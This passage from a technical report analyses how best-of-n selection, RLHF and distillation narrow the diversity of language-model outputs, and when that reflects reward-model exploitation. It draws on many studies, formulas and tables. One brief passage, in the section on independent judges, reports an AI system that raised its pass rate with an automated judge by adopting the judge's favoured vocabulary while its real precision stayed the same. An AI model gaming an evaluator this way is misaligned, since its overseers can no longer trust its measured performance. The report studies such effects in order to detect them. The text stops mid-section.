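RLHF also differs from selection in how it explores. Training usually draws a small group of answers from the current model, scores them and adjusts the weights. As the model concentrates on one approach, it stops producing the alternatives, so training no longer scores them. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata (2026), in *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training*, point out that if every answer in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group under common training methods. Best-of-n draws from an unchanged base model, so a rare answer is as likely to enter the thousandth pool as the first.

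A model trained with RLHF also uses the same weights for every prompt. If training rewards numbered lists in answers about cooking, the model may start writing lists about history too, even if the reward model would score prose higher there. Best-of-n instead selects each history answer by comparing its score with those of other samples for the same prompt. Training could therefore reduce diversity across prompts in a way that selection cannot, which may help explain why lists became so common after RLHF in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

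Trained models can have habits as specific as reusing a character's name. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes these recurring names as a kind of fingerprint, such as Elara in stories by Google's Gemma models. Selection could make the name more or less common, but the habit comes from the model.

RLHF can also produce answers that the base model would practically never write. Best-of-n can raise an answer's probability by a factor of at most n, while RLHF has no such limit, although the KL penalty discourages large increases. Answers with very high reward scores may be excellent, or the reward model may score them too highly because they resemble nothing in the preference data. In either case, RLHF can make the model converge on a phrase or format that would almost never appear in 1,000 samples from the base model.

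### Where diversity falls during training

Much of the narrowing can occur before any reward model is involved, though "RLHF" is often used to mean all of a language model's training after pretraining. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, April 2026) traces this narrowing through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released the weights from each stage of training.

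The researchers compared 13 versions of one pretrained model, each with 7 billion parameters. The Think line first learns from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other language models, and the Instruct line from a broader mix of sources. Both then go through DPO, followed by reinforcement learning. The RL-Zero models go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6, across 15 tasks that included summaries, mathematics, stories and contested questions.

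The table shows the average change in embedding distance between answers to the same prompt, as a percentage of the pretrained model's value:

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In the Think line, nearly all the loss of diversity came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The Instruct line started from the Think line's fine-tuned model and regained a median of 40% of the lost diversity when trained on broader data. It then lost more during DPO than the Think line did, partly because it had more left to lose. The choice of examples can therefore matter as much as the use of preferences, although this comparison does not fully separate the two.

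The loss of diversity was mainly in meaning rather than wording. On requests for stories, the Think line's distinct-word score rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the embedding distance between its stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A language model judge preferred those stories to the pretrained model's in more than 97% of comparisons. On PRISM, which includes questions about values, the Think line's diversity, measured by embedding distance, fell by 78%.

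Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues removed the wrong answers from six automatically checked tasks and measured diversity again. The share of the loss that remained was 83% on a test of following detailed instructions, 57% to 64% on mathematics, and below 10% on one programming test.

The small loss in the RL-Zero line does not show that RLHF is harmless. Its reinforcement learning mostly used rewards that a program could check, with no KL penalty, instead of scores from a reward model trained on human preferences. The RL-Zero models were also much less accurate than the fully trained ones on several tasks, so they had changed less in other ways too.

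In a closer test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real user requests with a preference reward model and then measured the diversity of its answers to creative questions. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.193 under two common training methods, but word diversity rose from 0.413 to about 0.50, and the number of distinct kinds of answer barely changed. The loss of diversity was much smaller than in Olmo 3, but the starting models, training and prompts all differed.

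### A preference for typical text

A reward model can favour common answers because the people who supplied its training data did. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this *typicality bias* and trace it to findings in psychology that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(base probability),

where a positive α means that raters prefer typical text even when it is no better.

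The estimates of α come from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. The two answers in each pair had the same correctness rating, but the more typical one still tended to receive the higher helpfulness rating. The estimates were 0.57 and 0.65, using two different language models to measure typicality. This is good evidence of a preference for typical text, but answers matched on correctness may still differ in other ways, such as clarity.

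If several answers have the same true quality, the RLHF formula raises their base probabilities to the power 1 + α/τ. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. If α equals τ, the power is 2, and the shares become 66%, 24% and 11%. If α is four times τ, they become 92%, 7% and 1%. These figures illustrate the formula and are not predictions for HelpSteer. The researchers measured typicality as the average log probability of each word or word fragment, so their estimates of α cannot be used directly in a formula based on the probability of a whole answer.

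The bias would also affect selection, because best-of-n ranks the jokes by base probability for any α above zero. With four candidates, the most common joke is selected 94% of the time. In this special case, best-of-4 narrows the output more than RLHF does with α = 4τ. Real differences in quality, or random errors in the scores, would weaken the effect by sometimes ranking a rarer joke first.

Typicality bias also makes a rise in diversity at small budgets, like the one in the example with the dull answer, less likely. *Verbalized Sampling* tests the bias in preference data and its consequences for trained models, but not for best-of-n, so the bias's effect there is a prediction from the mathematics.

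### Selecting from a model that is already narrow

Many developers would apply best-of-n to a model already trained with RLHF or a similar method, so the candidates are more alike before selection begins. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces this similarity to such models' next-word probabilities, which can be so concentrated that repeated draws give almost no variety.

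The gain from best-of-n depends on the spread of the candidates' scores. If scores are normally distributed and training halves their standard deviation, the gain also halves at every budget. RLHF doesn't always reduce this spread, and in the ideal normal example it left the spread unchanged. Candidates can therefore be similar in meaning and still differ in score.

Results from Olmo 3 show that sampling several answers can help much less when the answers vary less. The results are for majority voting, which differs from best-of-n but also depends on varied candidates. On a set of school mathematics problems, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the pretrained model's accuracy by 24 percentage points. It added 0.4 points for the final Think model, which was already right 93% of the time. High accuracy explains part of the difference, but of two versions that both had about 49% accuracy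 on algebra, the one whose correct answers were twice as varied gained 15 points and the other gained 7.

Selection can also remove less diversity when the pool is already narrow. If a trained model gives its highest-scoring short answer 95% of the time, best-of-n can raise that share by at most 5 percentage points. The KL divergence of the best-of-n distribution from the trained model cannot exceed log(1/0.95), or about 0.05 nats, at any sample budget.

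Suppose a model trained with RLHF gives one answer 95% of the time and another answer 5% of the time. If the rarer answer scores higher, increasing n can first increase variety and then reduce it again as the rarer answer becomes dominant. The two answers are selected about equally often at n = 14, and the rarer one is selected 96% of the time at n = 64. This could happen when the reward model used for selection scores answers differently from the one used in training. If the same reward model is used for both, selection is more likely to reinforce the answers that training made common.

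### Turning selected answers into training data

Best-of-n chooses among samples separately for each prompt and leaves the base model's weights unchanged, so turning selection off restores the model's variety. *Distillation*, or training a model to imitate the winners of best-of-n, builds those choices into the weights, so the variety can't be restored this way.

Gui and colleagues tested several forms of distillation with Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. They drew eight answers per prompt and kept the best and worst, as judged by a public reward model. Training only on the best answers barely improved the model. Training on the contrast between best and worst worked better, but this objective could be met by making both less likely, and the model's answers tended to become very long. Their method, BoNBoN, combines the two objectives and achieved high win rates with little change in length.

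BoNBoN sets the strength of the contrast from the mathematics of selection. On average, best-of-n raises the log probability of the best answer relative to the worst by

(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)).

For n = 8, this is about 18 nats, which is large because best-of-8 makes the lowest-ranked answers extremely unlikely. Gui and colleagues report win rates, KL and length, none of which shows whether the distilled model's answers became more alike.

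BOND, the distillation method of Sessa and colleagues, trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution by combining two penalties. The first applies when the model misses answers that best-of-n returns, and can spread its output too widely. The second applies when it gives answers that best-of-n rarely returns, and can limit it to too few answers. In a summarisation experiment that imitated best-of-8, an equal mixture of the two reduced both kinds of error. A distilled model can therefore be more or less varied than best-of-n itself, depending on the training objective.

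BOND can also repeat the process, using each new model as the starting point for the next round. The budgets multiply across rounds, so sixteen perfect rounds with n = 2 would reproduce best-of-65,536. A developer could therefore reach the effects of a very large sample budget without drawing a large pool, although in practice errors from each round would accumulate.

Ordinary imitation does not have to make a model's outputs less diverse than its training data. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, fine-tuned four language models on human survey responses. Before fine-tuning, three of them repeated answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did (median across questions). With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. On programming problems, some models' solutions were initially more varied than people's, and fine-tuning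 reduced their diversity towards the human level.

This suggests that a distilled model will approach the diversity of the selected answers, given enough data. But a developer who keeps only one winner per prompt never shows the model two good answers to the same prompt. The model has to learn from other prompts how much variety is acceptable, and the winners for those prompts may share a template.

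Gurung and colleagues show what a model can miss when it learns from its own successful answers. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems that it had solved at most twice in 64 attempts. In one version, they drew 64 ordinary answers per problem and kept the correct ones. In another, they asked the model to list different approaches and write four answers using them, and again kept the correct ones. They counted how many similarly difficult test problems each model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

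| Training data | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 21.9% |
| Correct answers from 64 ordinary draws | 21.5% |
| Correct answers from four varied draws | 30.2% |
| Incorrect answers from four varied draws | 29.1% |

Training on ordinary successful answers slightly raised the model's first-attempt success rate, from 0.5% to 1.0%, but did not widen the range of problems it could solve. Training on varied answers helped much more, even when those answers were wrong. The successful answers were selected for correctness, not preference, and solving more problems is only indirect evidence of diversity. Still, the result suggests that training on selected answers can repeat approaches the model already favours.

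A few studies follow diversity over several rounds. *DIVE* (2025) compares ordinary self-improvement with a version designed to preserve variety. The modified version was more diverse in every round on all six measures, and the gap grew over time. *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar advantage for training several models in distinct roles over training a single model. A growing gap alone does not show how much diversity the ordinary method lost, since part of the gap could come from gains in the other version.

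Performance can also fall over repeated rounds. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the average score of a system trained on mathematics problems it generated itself fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 by the fifth. A version that penalised repeated problems kept improving and reached 52.6. This suggests a link between repetition and the decline, but the scores measure mathematical ability, not how similar the answers became.

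*Break Step* (2026) measures the loss more directly. In each round, a model continued 4,200 prompts, a quality filter kept 2,100 of the results, and the researchers trained on those. Word diversity fell at different speeds across eight models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, fastest in a group that included Minitron-4B and slowest in SmolLM2-1.7B. The researchers used the same random seed in each round, which may have affected how fast diversity fell. Each round began with a fresh copy of the original weights, so the loss could pass from one round to the next only through the filtered text.

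## When uniform answers mean reward model exploitation and when they mean better answers

If a best-of-n system answers nearly every request with a numbered list, the reward model may be overrating lists, or lists may suit the requests. A diversity measure cannot distinguish these cases. Telling them apart requires knowing why selection favours lists and how useful lists are to readers.

### From uniformity to exploitation

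The case for exploitation runs as follows:

1. The selected answers share a feature more often than the base model's own answers do.
2. They share it because the reward model gives answers with that feature a higher score.
3. People value the feature less than the score implies.
4. Selection is therefore exploiting an error in the reward model.

Each premise can be false. The selected answers may share a feature because the base model already used it, or seem less varied only because they are longer.

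Even if selection made the feature more common, the reward model may be responding to something else. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which negative texts contain more typos. A reward model that penalised typos and ignored sentiment would still give the negative texts lower scores. Similarly, thorough answers may contain more lists, which would explain why lists spread even under a reward model that showed almost no preference for them in matched pairs.

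The premise about what people value is the hardest to establish. Reward models learn from people's choices, so a bonus for lists may be accurate. Suppose people prefer the list version of an otherwise equal answer 60% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct bonus is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41 points. Even if a reward model adds exactly 0.41, best-of-n selection with a large sample budget could still return a list nearly every time if the scores have a ceiling. As with the kitchen question, people who would have preferred prose then get an answer they like less, even though the scores are accurate.

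It also matters which people we ask. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how models can respond to human disagreement, argues that researchers should state whose judgements define success, whether those of a whole population, a country or region, or a smaller group. A bonus can be right for the raters who supplied the training data but too high for the users of a particular service. Raters also usually compare single answers, so their comparisons can't show that a reader may like bold headings in the first answer and be tired of them by the twentieth.

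An error in the scores matters only if it changes which answer ranks first. Overrating a feature that every candidate shares has no effect. An error can also favour an answer that is already the best, as when a reward model overrates lists on a question best answered with a list.

### Why better selection should narrow the answers

There are usually more ways to answer badly than to answer well. A base model can get facts wrong, misread the question or go off topic, and each of these failures takes many forms. Removing the bad answers makes the remaining ones more alike, even if the reward model scores all the good ones equally.

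Selecting better answers can remove almost all diversity. Suppose a base model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of 70 different wrong answers 1% of the time. Two answers sampled from it match 9.7% of the time. With n = 16 and a scorer that always ranks the right answer first, best-of-n returns the right answer 99.7% of the time, and two runs match 99.3% of the time. This loss of diversity is an improvement because the variation came from wrong answers.

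Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that something similar explains most of the apparent loss of diversity from preference tuning. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with its tuned chat version, drawing five answers to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. On the controversial questions, the overlap in vocabulary between two answers rose from 17% to 36% after tuning. The average helpfulness rating from GPT-4 rose from 2.2 to 4.8 out of 5.

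The tuned model's answers were also longer, averaging 412 words instead of 37, and one answer often contained points that the original model had spread over several attempts. On the open-ended requests, GPT-4 tended to rate the original model's answers as unhelpful when they contained information that the tuned model left out. Lake and colleagues conclude that tuning suppressed little useful information.

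These results support the argument, with two reservations. Longer answers share more vocabulary for reasons unrelated to their ideas. GPT-4 judged both what was missing and how helpful that material was, so any preference it has for chatbot-style replies could have led it to undervalue the missing material.

Best-of-n could produce the same pattern only if the base model sometimes writes replies that combine several points. A reward model that gives thorough replies higher scores would then tend to select these, and they would resemble one another because each makes most of the same points.

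Removing bad answers can explain narrowing only while bad answers remain. Once every selected answer is good, any further loss of diversity must come from preferences among good answers. Such losses occur in training. When Karouzos and colleagues set aside wrong answers to mathematics problems, more than half of the diversity loss remained. When a single bad answer dominates, as in the example with the dull answer, removing it increases variety instead.

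### Four kinds of request

How well each argument applies depends on the request. Every run should answer "What is 17 × 24?" with 408, so convergence on that number is a success. But a reward model that gives high scores to confident working could also lead to a neatly presented 398 being selected every time. The answers would be equally uniform in both cases, and only checking the multiplication would distinguish them. Even correct answers don't need the same wording around the number, such as an identical opening sentence.

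Numbered steps suit instructions for bleeding a radiator, because the order matters and the reader may have to stop and find their place. If selection makes such lists more common, people may well value the format as much as the scores imply. The same lists can still reflect exploitation, because if the reward model overrates thoroughness, selection might favor twelve steps where only five are necessary. Readers who would choose a list over prose might still prefer the shorter list, so the format and the padding need separate tests.

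Good poems about autumn have much less reason to resemble one another. Better selection should remove clumsy rhythms and confused images, but many different poems would remain. If the winners are all rhymed quatrains about falling leaves, the reward model must score that kind of poem higher. Those scores could still be accurate, because people often like familiar writing. Someone who asks for one poem may be pleased with it, but an editor who asks for twenty would find them monotonous.

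People can disagree about the purpose of varied answers to a contested political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes three aims. Under *Overton pluralism*, a system presents the whole range of reasonable views, possibly within a single answer. Under *steerable pluralism*, it reliably takes the perspective a user requests. Under *distributional pluralism*, its answers across many runs match the spread of views in a chosen population.

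A system that presents both sides every time is uniform in stance but may fully satisfy the Overton aim. Lake and colleagues found that Llama 2 usually answered controversial questions with yes or no before tuning, while the chat version presented both perspectives far more often and was more consistent across samples.

A system that answered a political question yes in 60% of runs and no in 40% would look more diverse than one that always used a balanced template, and might match public opinion exactly, but each user would get only one side. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) makes the general point that no individual user experiences the spread of answers across users. Exploitation is also possible with the balanced template, if the reward model rewards phrases such as "there are valid arguments on both sides" whether or not the arguments follow.

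Across these requests, uniformity and exploitation can occur together or separately:

| | Scores reflect what people value | Scores overrate the winners |
|---|---|---|
| Selected answers are alike | Every run gives 408 | Every run gives the same well-presented wrong product |
| Selected answers vary | The poems differ and readers like them | Each poem wins because of a different scoring error |

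Ordinary noise in the score can lead to exploitation without making answers uniform. Gao and colleagues consider a score that equals true quality plus an independent error. If both are normally distributed with the same spread, error accounts on average for half of the selected answer's lead over the average answer, at any sample budget. With 1,000 candidates, the selected answer's true quality averages 2.3 standard deviations above the base model's, compared with 3.2 for a perfect scorer. If the errors are unrelated to format, phrasing and ideas, the selected answers can be as varied in those respects as the base model's answers.

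Variety can even result from exploitation. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which trains a model to give several different good answers, warns that a model can earn a reward for diversity by producing irrelevant, malformed or superficially different text. Its training method therefore rewards diversity only in answers that pass a quality threshold.

### Counting only the good answers

Measures of diversity can include a similar threshold. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) compared related Llama models at different stages of training. Some had only been trained to imitate examples (supervised fine-tuning), while others had also gone through preference tuning, by reinforcement learning or direct preference optimisation.

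One test used 108 open-ended programming tasks. Each described an input, such as sets of four real numbers, and left the model to decide what the program should do with it. For every task, the researchers generated 32 programs and ran them on the same test inputs. A program was valid if it ran without errors and always returned something, and two valid programs counted as the same if they produced identical outputs throughout. The other test used 100 prompts for creative writing. A language model rated the quality of each story and the similarity of pairs from 0 to 1, and each pair scored

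quality of A × quality of B × (1 − similarity).

Under this formula, two completely different stories that each have a quality of 0.5 get a score of 0.25. Two stories that each have a quality of 0.9 and a similarity of 0.6 score higher, at 0.32, because the gain in quality outweighs the loss of variety.

The table compares preference-tuned models with the pretrained models they came from. The figures are effect sizes, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. A positive figure means the preference-tuned models were more diverse.

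| Task | Diversity ignoring quality | Diversity counting quality |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | −2.29 | 1.29 |
| Creative writing | −4.58 | 1.53 |

For creative writing, the same language model judged similarity for both figures, so the reversal comes entirely from counting quality. The preference-tuned models wrote stories that were more alike but so much better that they scored higher overall.

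Among valid programs, those from preference-tuned models were less varied than those from models trained only to imitate examples, with an effect size of −1.31. Tuning narrowed the range of working programs but produced enough additional ones to make up for it. The published scoring rule also counts two programs as different when one works and the other fails. If valid programs rose from 10% to 50% of a model's output, such pairs would rise from 18% to 50% of all pairs, so part of the measured gain in diversity could reflect greater reliability rather than a wider range of ideas.

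Shypula and colleagues studied this trade-off in training, but it could also occur under best-of-n selection. If a base model gave a usable story idea a quarter of the time, spread evenly over 100 ideas, a user would find about 8 different usable ideas in 32 answers. If selection made every answer usable but left only 20 ideas, the user would find about 16. If it left only five ideas, the user could find at most five. Losing variety leaves the user with fewer different usable ideas only when the loss outweighs the gain in usable answers.

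A quality threshold has to suit the task. A program that runs may still be pointless, and a judge who rates unusual stories as poor would hide their loss. A low threshold set by people who use the answers would give better evidence than a high one set by a reward model.

### Do reward models recognise equally good answers?

If people rate several answers about equally, an accurate reward model should give them similar scores. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with 15 answers to each of 50 open-ended prompts. Twenty-five people rated each answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average ratings with the scores of six leading reward models.

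The scores and the ratings agreed less closely among answers of similar quality and among those on which raters disagreed most. Separate pairwise comparisons, with 25 judgements per pair, showed the same two declines. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models handle open-ended answers poorly when tastes differ and the answers are about equally good.

The correlation would fall somewhat even if the reward models were no less accurate on those answers. Suppose scores equal true quality plus an independent error with the same spread, so that the correlation between scores and quality is 0.71. If we keep only answers with half the spread in quality, the correlation falls to 0.45, although the errors have not changed. Answers that divide raters tend to have average ratings near the middle of the scale, so the same effect could apply to them. The lower correlations therefore do not show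 that the reward models make larger errors on these answers.

The errors still matter for best-of-n because the leading candidates tend to be close in quality. If quality is normally distributed, two random answers differ by 1.1 standard deviations on average, while the best two of 1,000 differ by about 0.3, so a small scoring error can easily change which one is selected. Such errors make the selected answers more alike only if they consistently favour one kind of answer, and the correlations with human ratings cannot show whether they do.

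### When more samples stop helping

Gao and colleagues' 2022 study is the classic measurement of overoptimisation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold* model, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller *proxy* reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They used a proxy to select answers by best-of-n and the gold model to grade the selected answers.

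The gold score, measured from the base model's average, followed the formula

R = d × (α − β × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model. The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downwards. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to the base model's level at twice that distance. The run up to 60,000 candidates confirmed the formula's prediction.

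Quality changes slowly with n because KL grows slowly with n. If quality peaks at n = 1,000, 91% of the maximum gain remains at n = 60,000. An earlier peak makes a large budget much riskier. If quality peaks at n = 16, only 37% of the maximum gain remains at n = 1,000, and by n = 60,000 the selected answers are worse than the base model's.

A falling gold score is good evidence that the proxy's errors have begun to outweigh its useful information, but it doesn't show that the answers have become more alike. Independent, normally distributed errors cannot cause the fall, because true quality would then keep rising with the proxy score, only more slowly. The errors must be of some other kind, and the proxy could be overrating either one shared template or many unrelated flaws.

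The test can also miss a template that the answers share, such as heavy use of bold text. If the gold model scores bold text highly but people care little for it, more bold text counts as better quality in the experiment. A proxy trained on the gold model's labels would also learn to score bold text highly, so both scores could rise while the answers became more uniform.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of preference data to the account. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. In their theoretical model, true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the average gain cannot exceed

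σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the probability that a particular response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The gain depends on the smaller of two limits, one set by selection pressure and the other by how much can be learned from the preference data. If pM is 100, the data limit is 5.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at about 550 candidates. Sampling more candidates than that does not raise the limit.

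The square-root-of-logarithm pattern closely fitted their experiments, both for best-of-n and for another method of shifting a model towards higher scores. With little preference data, a large budget may therefore keep making answers more uniform after it has stopped making them better. Aouad and colleagues did not measure diversity, so this is a prediction from the mathematics.

For questions with right and wrong answers, the competition between average score and spread that Yano and colleagues describe gives four patterns when scores are normally distributed:

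| Higher average score | Wider spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards 0% |

In all four patterns, the answers from separate runs eventually become either all right or all wrong, so convergence alone does not show whether the answers are good.

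In about 71% of cases in real data, right answers had a higher average reward score than wrong answers, but wrong answers' scores varied more. Under these conditions, accuracy is predicted to rise and then fall as n grows. Yet average accuracy generally kept rising. With one reward model, it went from 32.6% at n = 32 to 37.3% at n = 8,192. Many of the predicted declines may occur only at larger n.

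The scores may also depart from a normal distribution in a way that prevents the reversal. On school mathematics problems answered by a small Llama model, the scores of wrong answers had a longer lower tail than upper tail under all six reward models. Much of the wider spread in wrong answers' scores may therefore come from answers with very low scores, which best-of-n selection never picks.

In the subset of problems where selection eventually did harm, however, the same reward model's accuracy fell from 15.8% to 3.7% over the same range of budgets. These figures come from repeated draws on a collection of 10,000 responses, so more than half of the runs at n = 8,192 included the collection's top-scoring response. Accuracy on each problem therefore depended heavily on whether that one response was right. Average accuracy can hide such failures, so a test should report results for each type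 of prompt.

### Add or remove the template and rescore

Matched pairs are the most direct way to test whether a reward model favours a template, but changing only the template is hard. A language model asked to turn a list into prose may also correct the spelling or alter the tone. Reber and colleagues reduce this problem by rewriting twice.

In a hypothetical example, an answer written as a list contains several typos and scores 1.0. The list format adds 0.2 points and the typos subtract 0.3. Rewriting the answer as prose also corrects the typos, so the score rises to 1.1 and the list format appears to have lowered it. Turning the corrected prose back into a list raises the score to 1.3. Neither rewrite contains the typos, so the difference between their scores, 0.2, is the correct estimate of the list format's effect.

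This works if the accidental changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score adds to that of the template. It can fail if, for example, turning prose into a list always removes useful explanation, but turning a list into prose never restores it.

A clear difference in reward between the two versions of each rewritten answer shows that the reward model responds to the template, while no difference suggests that the template spreads because it accompanies something else. Neither result shows how much people value the template, so people need to compare the same pairs. On a properly calibrated Bradley-Terry scale, a bonus of 0.2 for a list predicts that people will choose the list 55% of the time. The bonus is accurate if they do, and too large if they choose the list only half the time. With about 400 judgements, that gap of five percentage points equals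 two standard errors.

These comparisons should cover several kinds of request, because people may like lists in instructions but dislike them in poems and letters. The average could then be near zero even though a bonus for lists is deserved in instructions and undeserved in the other two.

### Compare with an independent judge at each sample budget

A developer can also ask an independent judge to compare selected answers with the base model's answers at several values of n. The reward model's score will rise with n whether or not the answers improve, so the developer needs to know whether the judge's ratings also rise and whether variety falls among the answers the judge considers acceptable.

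| Independent judge's ratings | Variety among acceptable answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rise | Holds steady | Selection is removing poor answers |
| Rise | Falls | Answers are better, but users have less choice |
| Stay level | Falls | The reward model prefers one of several equally good kinds |
| Fall | Falls | The reward model overrates something the winners share |
| Fall | Holds steady | Different winners benefit from different scoring errors |

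The rescoring test can support these explanations. If ratings fall as a template spreads, and the template is the cause, removing it from the winners should recover some of the loss. If it doesn't, the template probably accompanies the problem without causing it. Scoring one fixed pool with two versions of a reward model, as *BiasReducer* does, also helps because any change in the winners must come from the reward model.

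The judge's biases can distort the result. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) reports that new instructions raised an AI system's pass rate with an automated judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had adopted vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but its precision in identifying defects, which did not depend on that vocabulary, stayed the same. Where possible, a test should therefore include an outcome that style cannot change, such as whether a program works or whether readers manage to bleed the radiator.

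A judge may also find no difference between answers. In *When Agents Disagree* (2026), judges that had taken no part in selection compared answers from copies of the same model, and all 756 verdicts were ties. If judges cannot tell the selected answers from the rejected ones, selection is not improving the answers by the judges' criteria. Many ties could also mean that the judges miss real differences in quality, so the test should include some pairs with a known difference.

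### Ask people to choose between sets

Someone looking for a story idea may want five different suggestions, and five excellent versions of one idea are not much help. To detect this problem, researchers can ask people whether they prefer a set of answers from the base model or a set chosen by best-of-n. They should also have the same people compare single answers.

The two results can conflict even when selection improves every answer. Suppose a user's liking for a random idea from the base model follows a normal curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Selection raises the mean to 0.5 but returns the same idea all five times. A selected answer then beats a single base-model answer 64% of the time. But the user's favorite of five different base-model ideas averages 1.16, compared with 0.5 for the selected set, and it beats the selected idea 71% of the time.

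A loss of diversity would not be exploitation if the reward model had judged each answer correctly. The loss comes from scoring answers one at a time. A more accurate reward model that also scores them individually would not fix it, because a fifth answer with the same good idea would still deserve a high score on its own.

Monitoring the quality of single answers would not reveal the problem either. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a 2026 study by Pandey of AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 86% and 88% while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. This was not a best-of-n system, but anyone tracking only its accuracy would have missed the loss of diversity.

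The sets of answers should match how people use the system. For brainstorming, a set should contain several answers to one prompt. For someone who uses a chatbot throughout the day, it should contain answers to different prompts, so that a repeated opening or format is noticeable. Someone who wants reliable instructions may have no use for variety, and for that person the relevant comparison is between single answers.

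## What happens to diversity when the selection rule or the reward model is changed

A researcher can test why selected answers share a template by keeping the candidates fixed and changing how the winner is chosen. Suppose most winners are lists, and the researcher corrects the reward model so that it no longer gives lists a bonus. If the lists disappear and an independent judge rates the new winners as highly as the old ones, the old reward model overrated lists, and selection was exploiting that error. If the ratings fall, either the lists made the answers better or the correction made the scores less accurate in some other way.

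### Correcting the reward model

*BiasReducer* comes closest to this experiment, with wordiness as the template. In the reward models it edits, a large network turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers, then a final layer multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. The method changes only those weights. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, it finds the direction in which the numbers vary with the feature and makes the score depend less on that direction. It makes each edit as strong as it can without losing more than two percentage points of accuracy on held-out preference data.

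One version applies a single edit, for the feature that most influences scores on the given prompts, and another combines up to four edits. By contrast, averaging several reward models does not remove any bonus they share.

The original and edited reward models scored identical pools of candidates from two small chat models. Claude Sonnet 5, which took no part in the selection, rated quality from 1 to 10 and separately marked answers as needlessly wordy. Each cell gives the result for the original reward model, the single edit and the combined edits:

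| Base model and budget | Quality | Needlessly wordy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, n = 16 | 4.84, 4.93, 4.97 | 65%, 56%, 55% | 246, 226, 221 |
| Qwen3-4B, n = 64 | 4.82, 4.86, 4.85 | 64%, 57%, 55% | 253, 227, 220 |
| Qwen3-4B, n = 256 | 4.96, 5.10, 4.97 | 65%, 59%, 59% | 265, 238, 228 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, n = 16 | 4.16, 4.36, 4.39 | 70%, 61%, 57% | 263, 232, 225 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, n = 64 | 4.54, 4.53, 4.58 | 72%, 62%, 57% | 263, 225, 218 |
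| Llama-3.2-3B, n = 256 | 4.43, 4.56, 4.49 | 74%, 66%, 62% | 267, 232, 225 |

The combined edits shortened the winning answers by 10% to 17%, and their quality, as rated by the judge, stayed the same or rose slightly. Selection had therefore been partly exploiting the original reward model's preference for long answers.

The judge was instructed to ignore length, bullet points and headings and to rate only substance. The experiment therefore shows that the shorter answers lost no substance, but it could not show whether readers prefer fuller or more formatted replies. Testing that would require human comparisons.

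Editing the reward models lowered wordiness at every budget, but the share of wordy winners still rose by three to five percentage points between n = 16 and n = 256. Changes this small could be chance. There are no results for n = 1, so it is unclear how much wordiness selection had added in the first place.

The best-of-n test did not measure diversity, and the shorter winners could still all follow one format.

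Training with the same reward model produced a larger drift. When *BiasReducer* used the original scores for reinforcement learning, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers that were needlessly wordy rose from 53% to 74%. With the edited scores it rose only to 58%, and quality was higher, at 4.53 against 4.29. These figures come from 100 test prompts and again do not measure diversity.

### Soft best-of-n

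Another approach leaves the scores alone and makes the choice less strict. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines the procedure in three steps:

1. Draw n answers from the base model.
2. Score each one with the reward model.
3. Pick the winner at random, giving each answer a probability proportional to exp(score/λ).

The number λ is a temperature. As it approaches zero, the procedure becomes ordinary best-of-n. As it grows very large, every candidate becomes equally likely to be selected, so the output follows the base model's distribution.

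The four replies to the kitchen question from the start of this report have these chances of winning:

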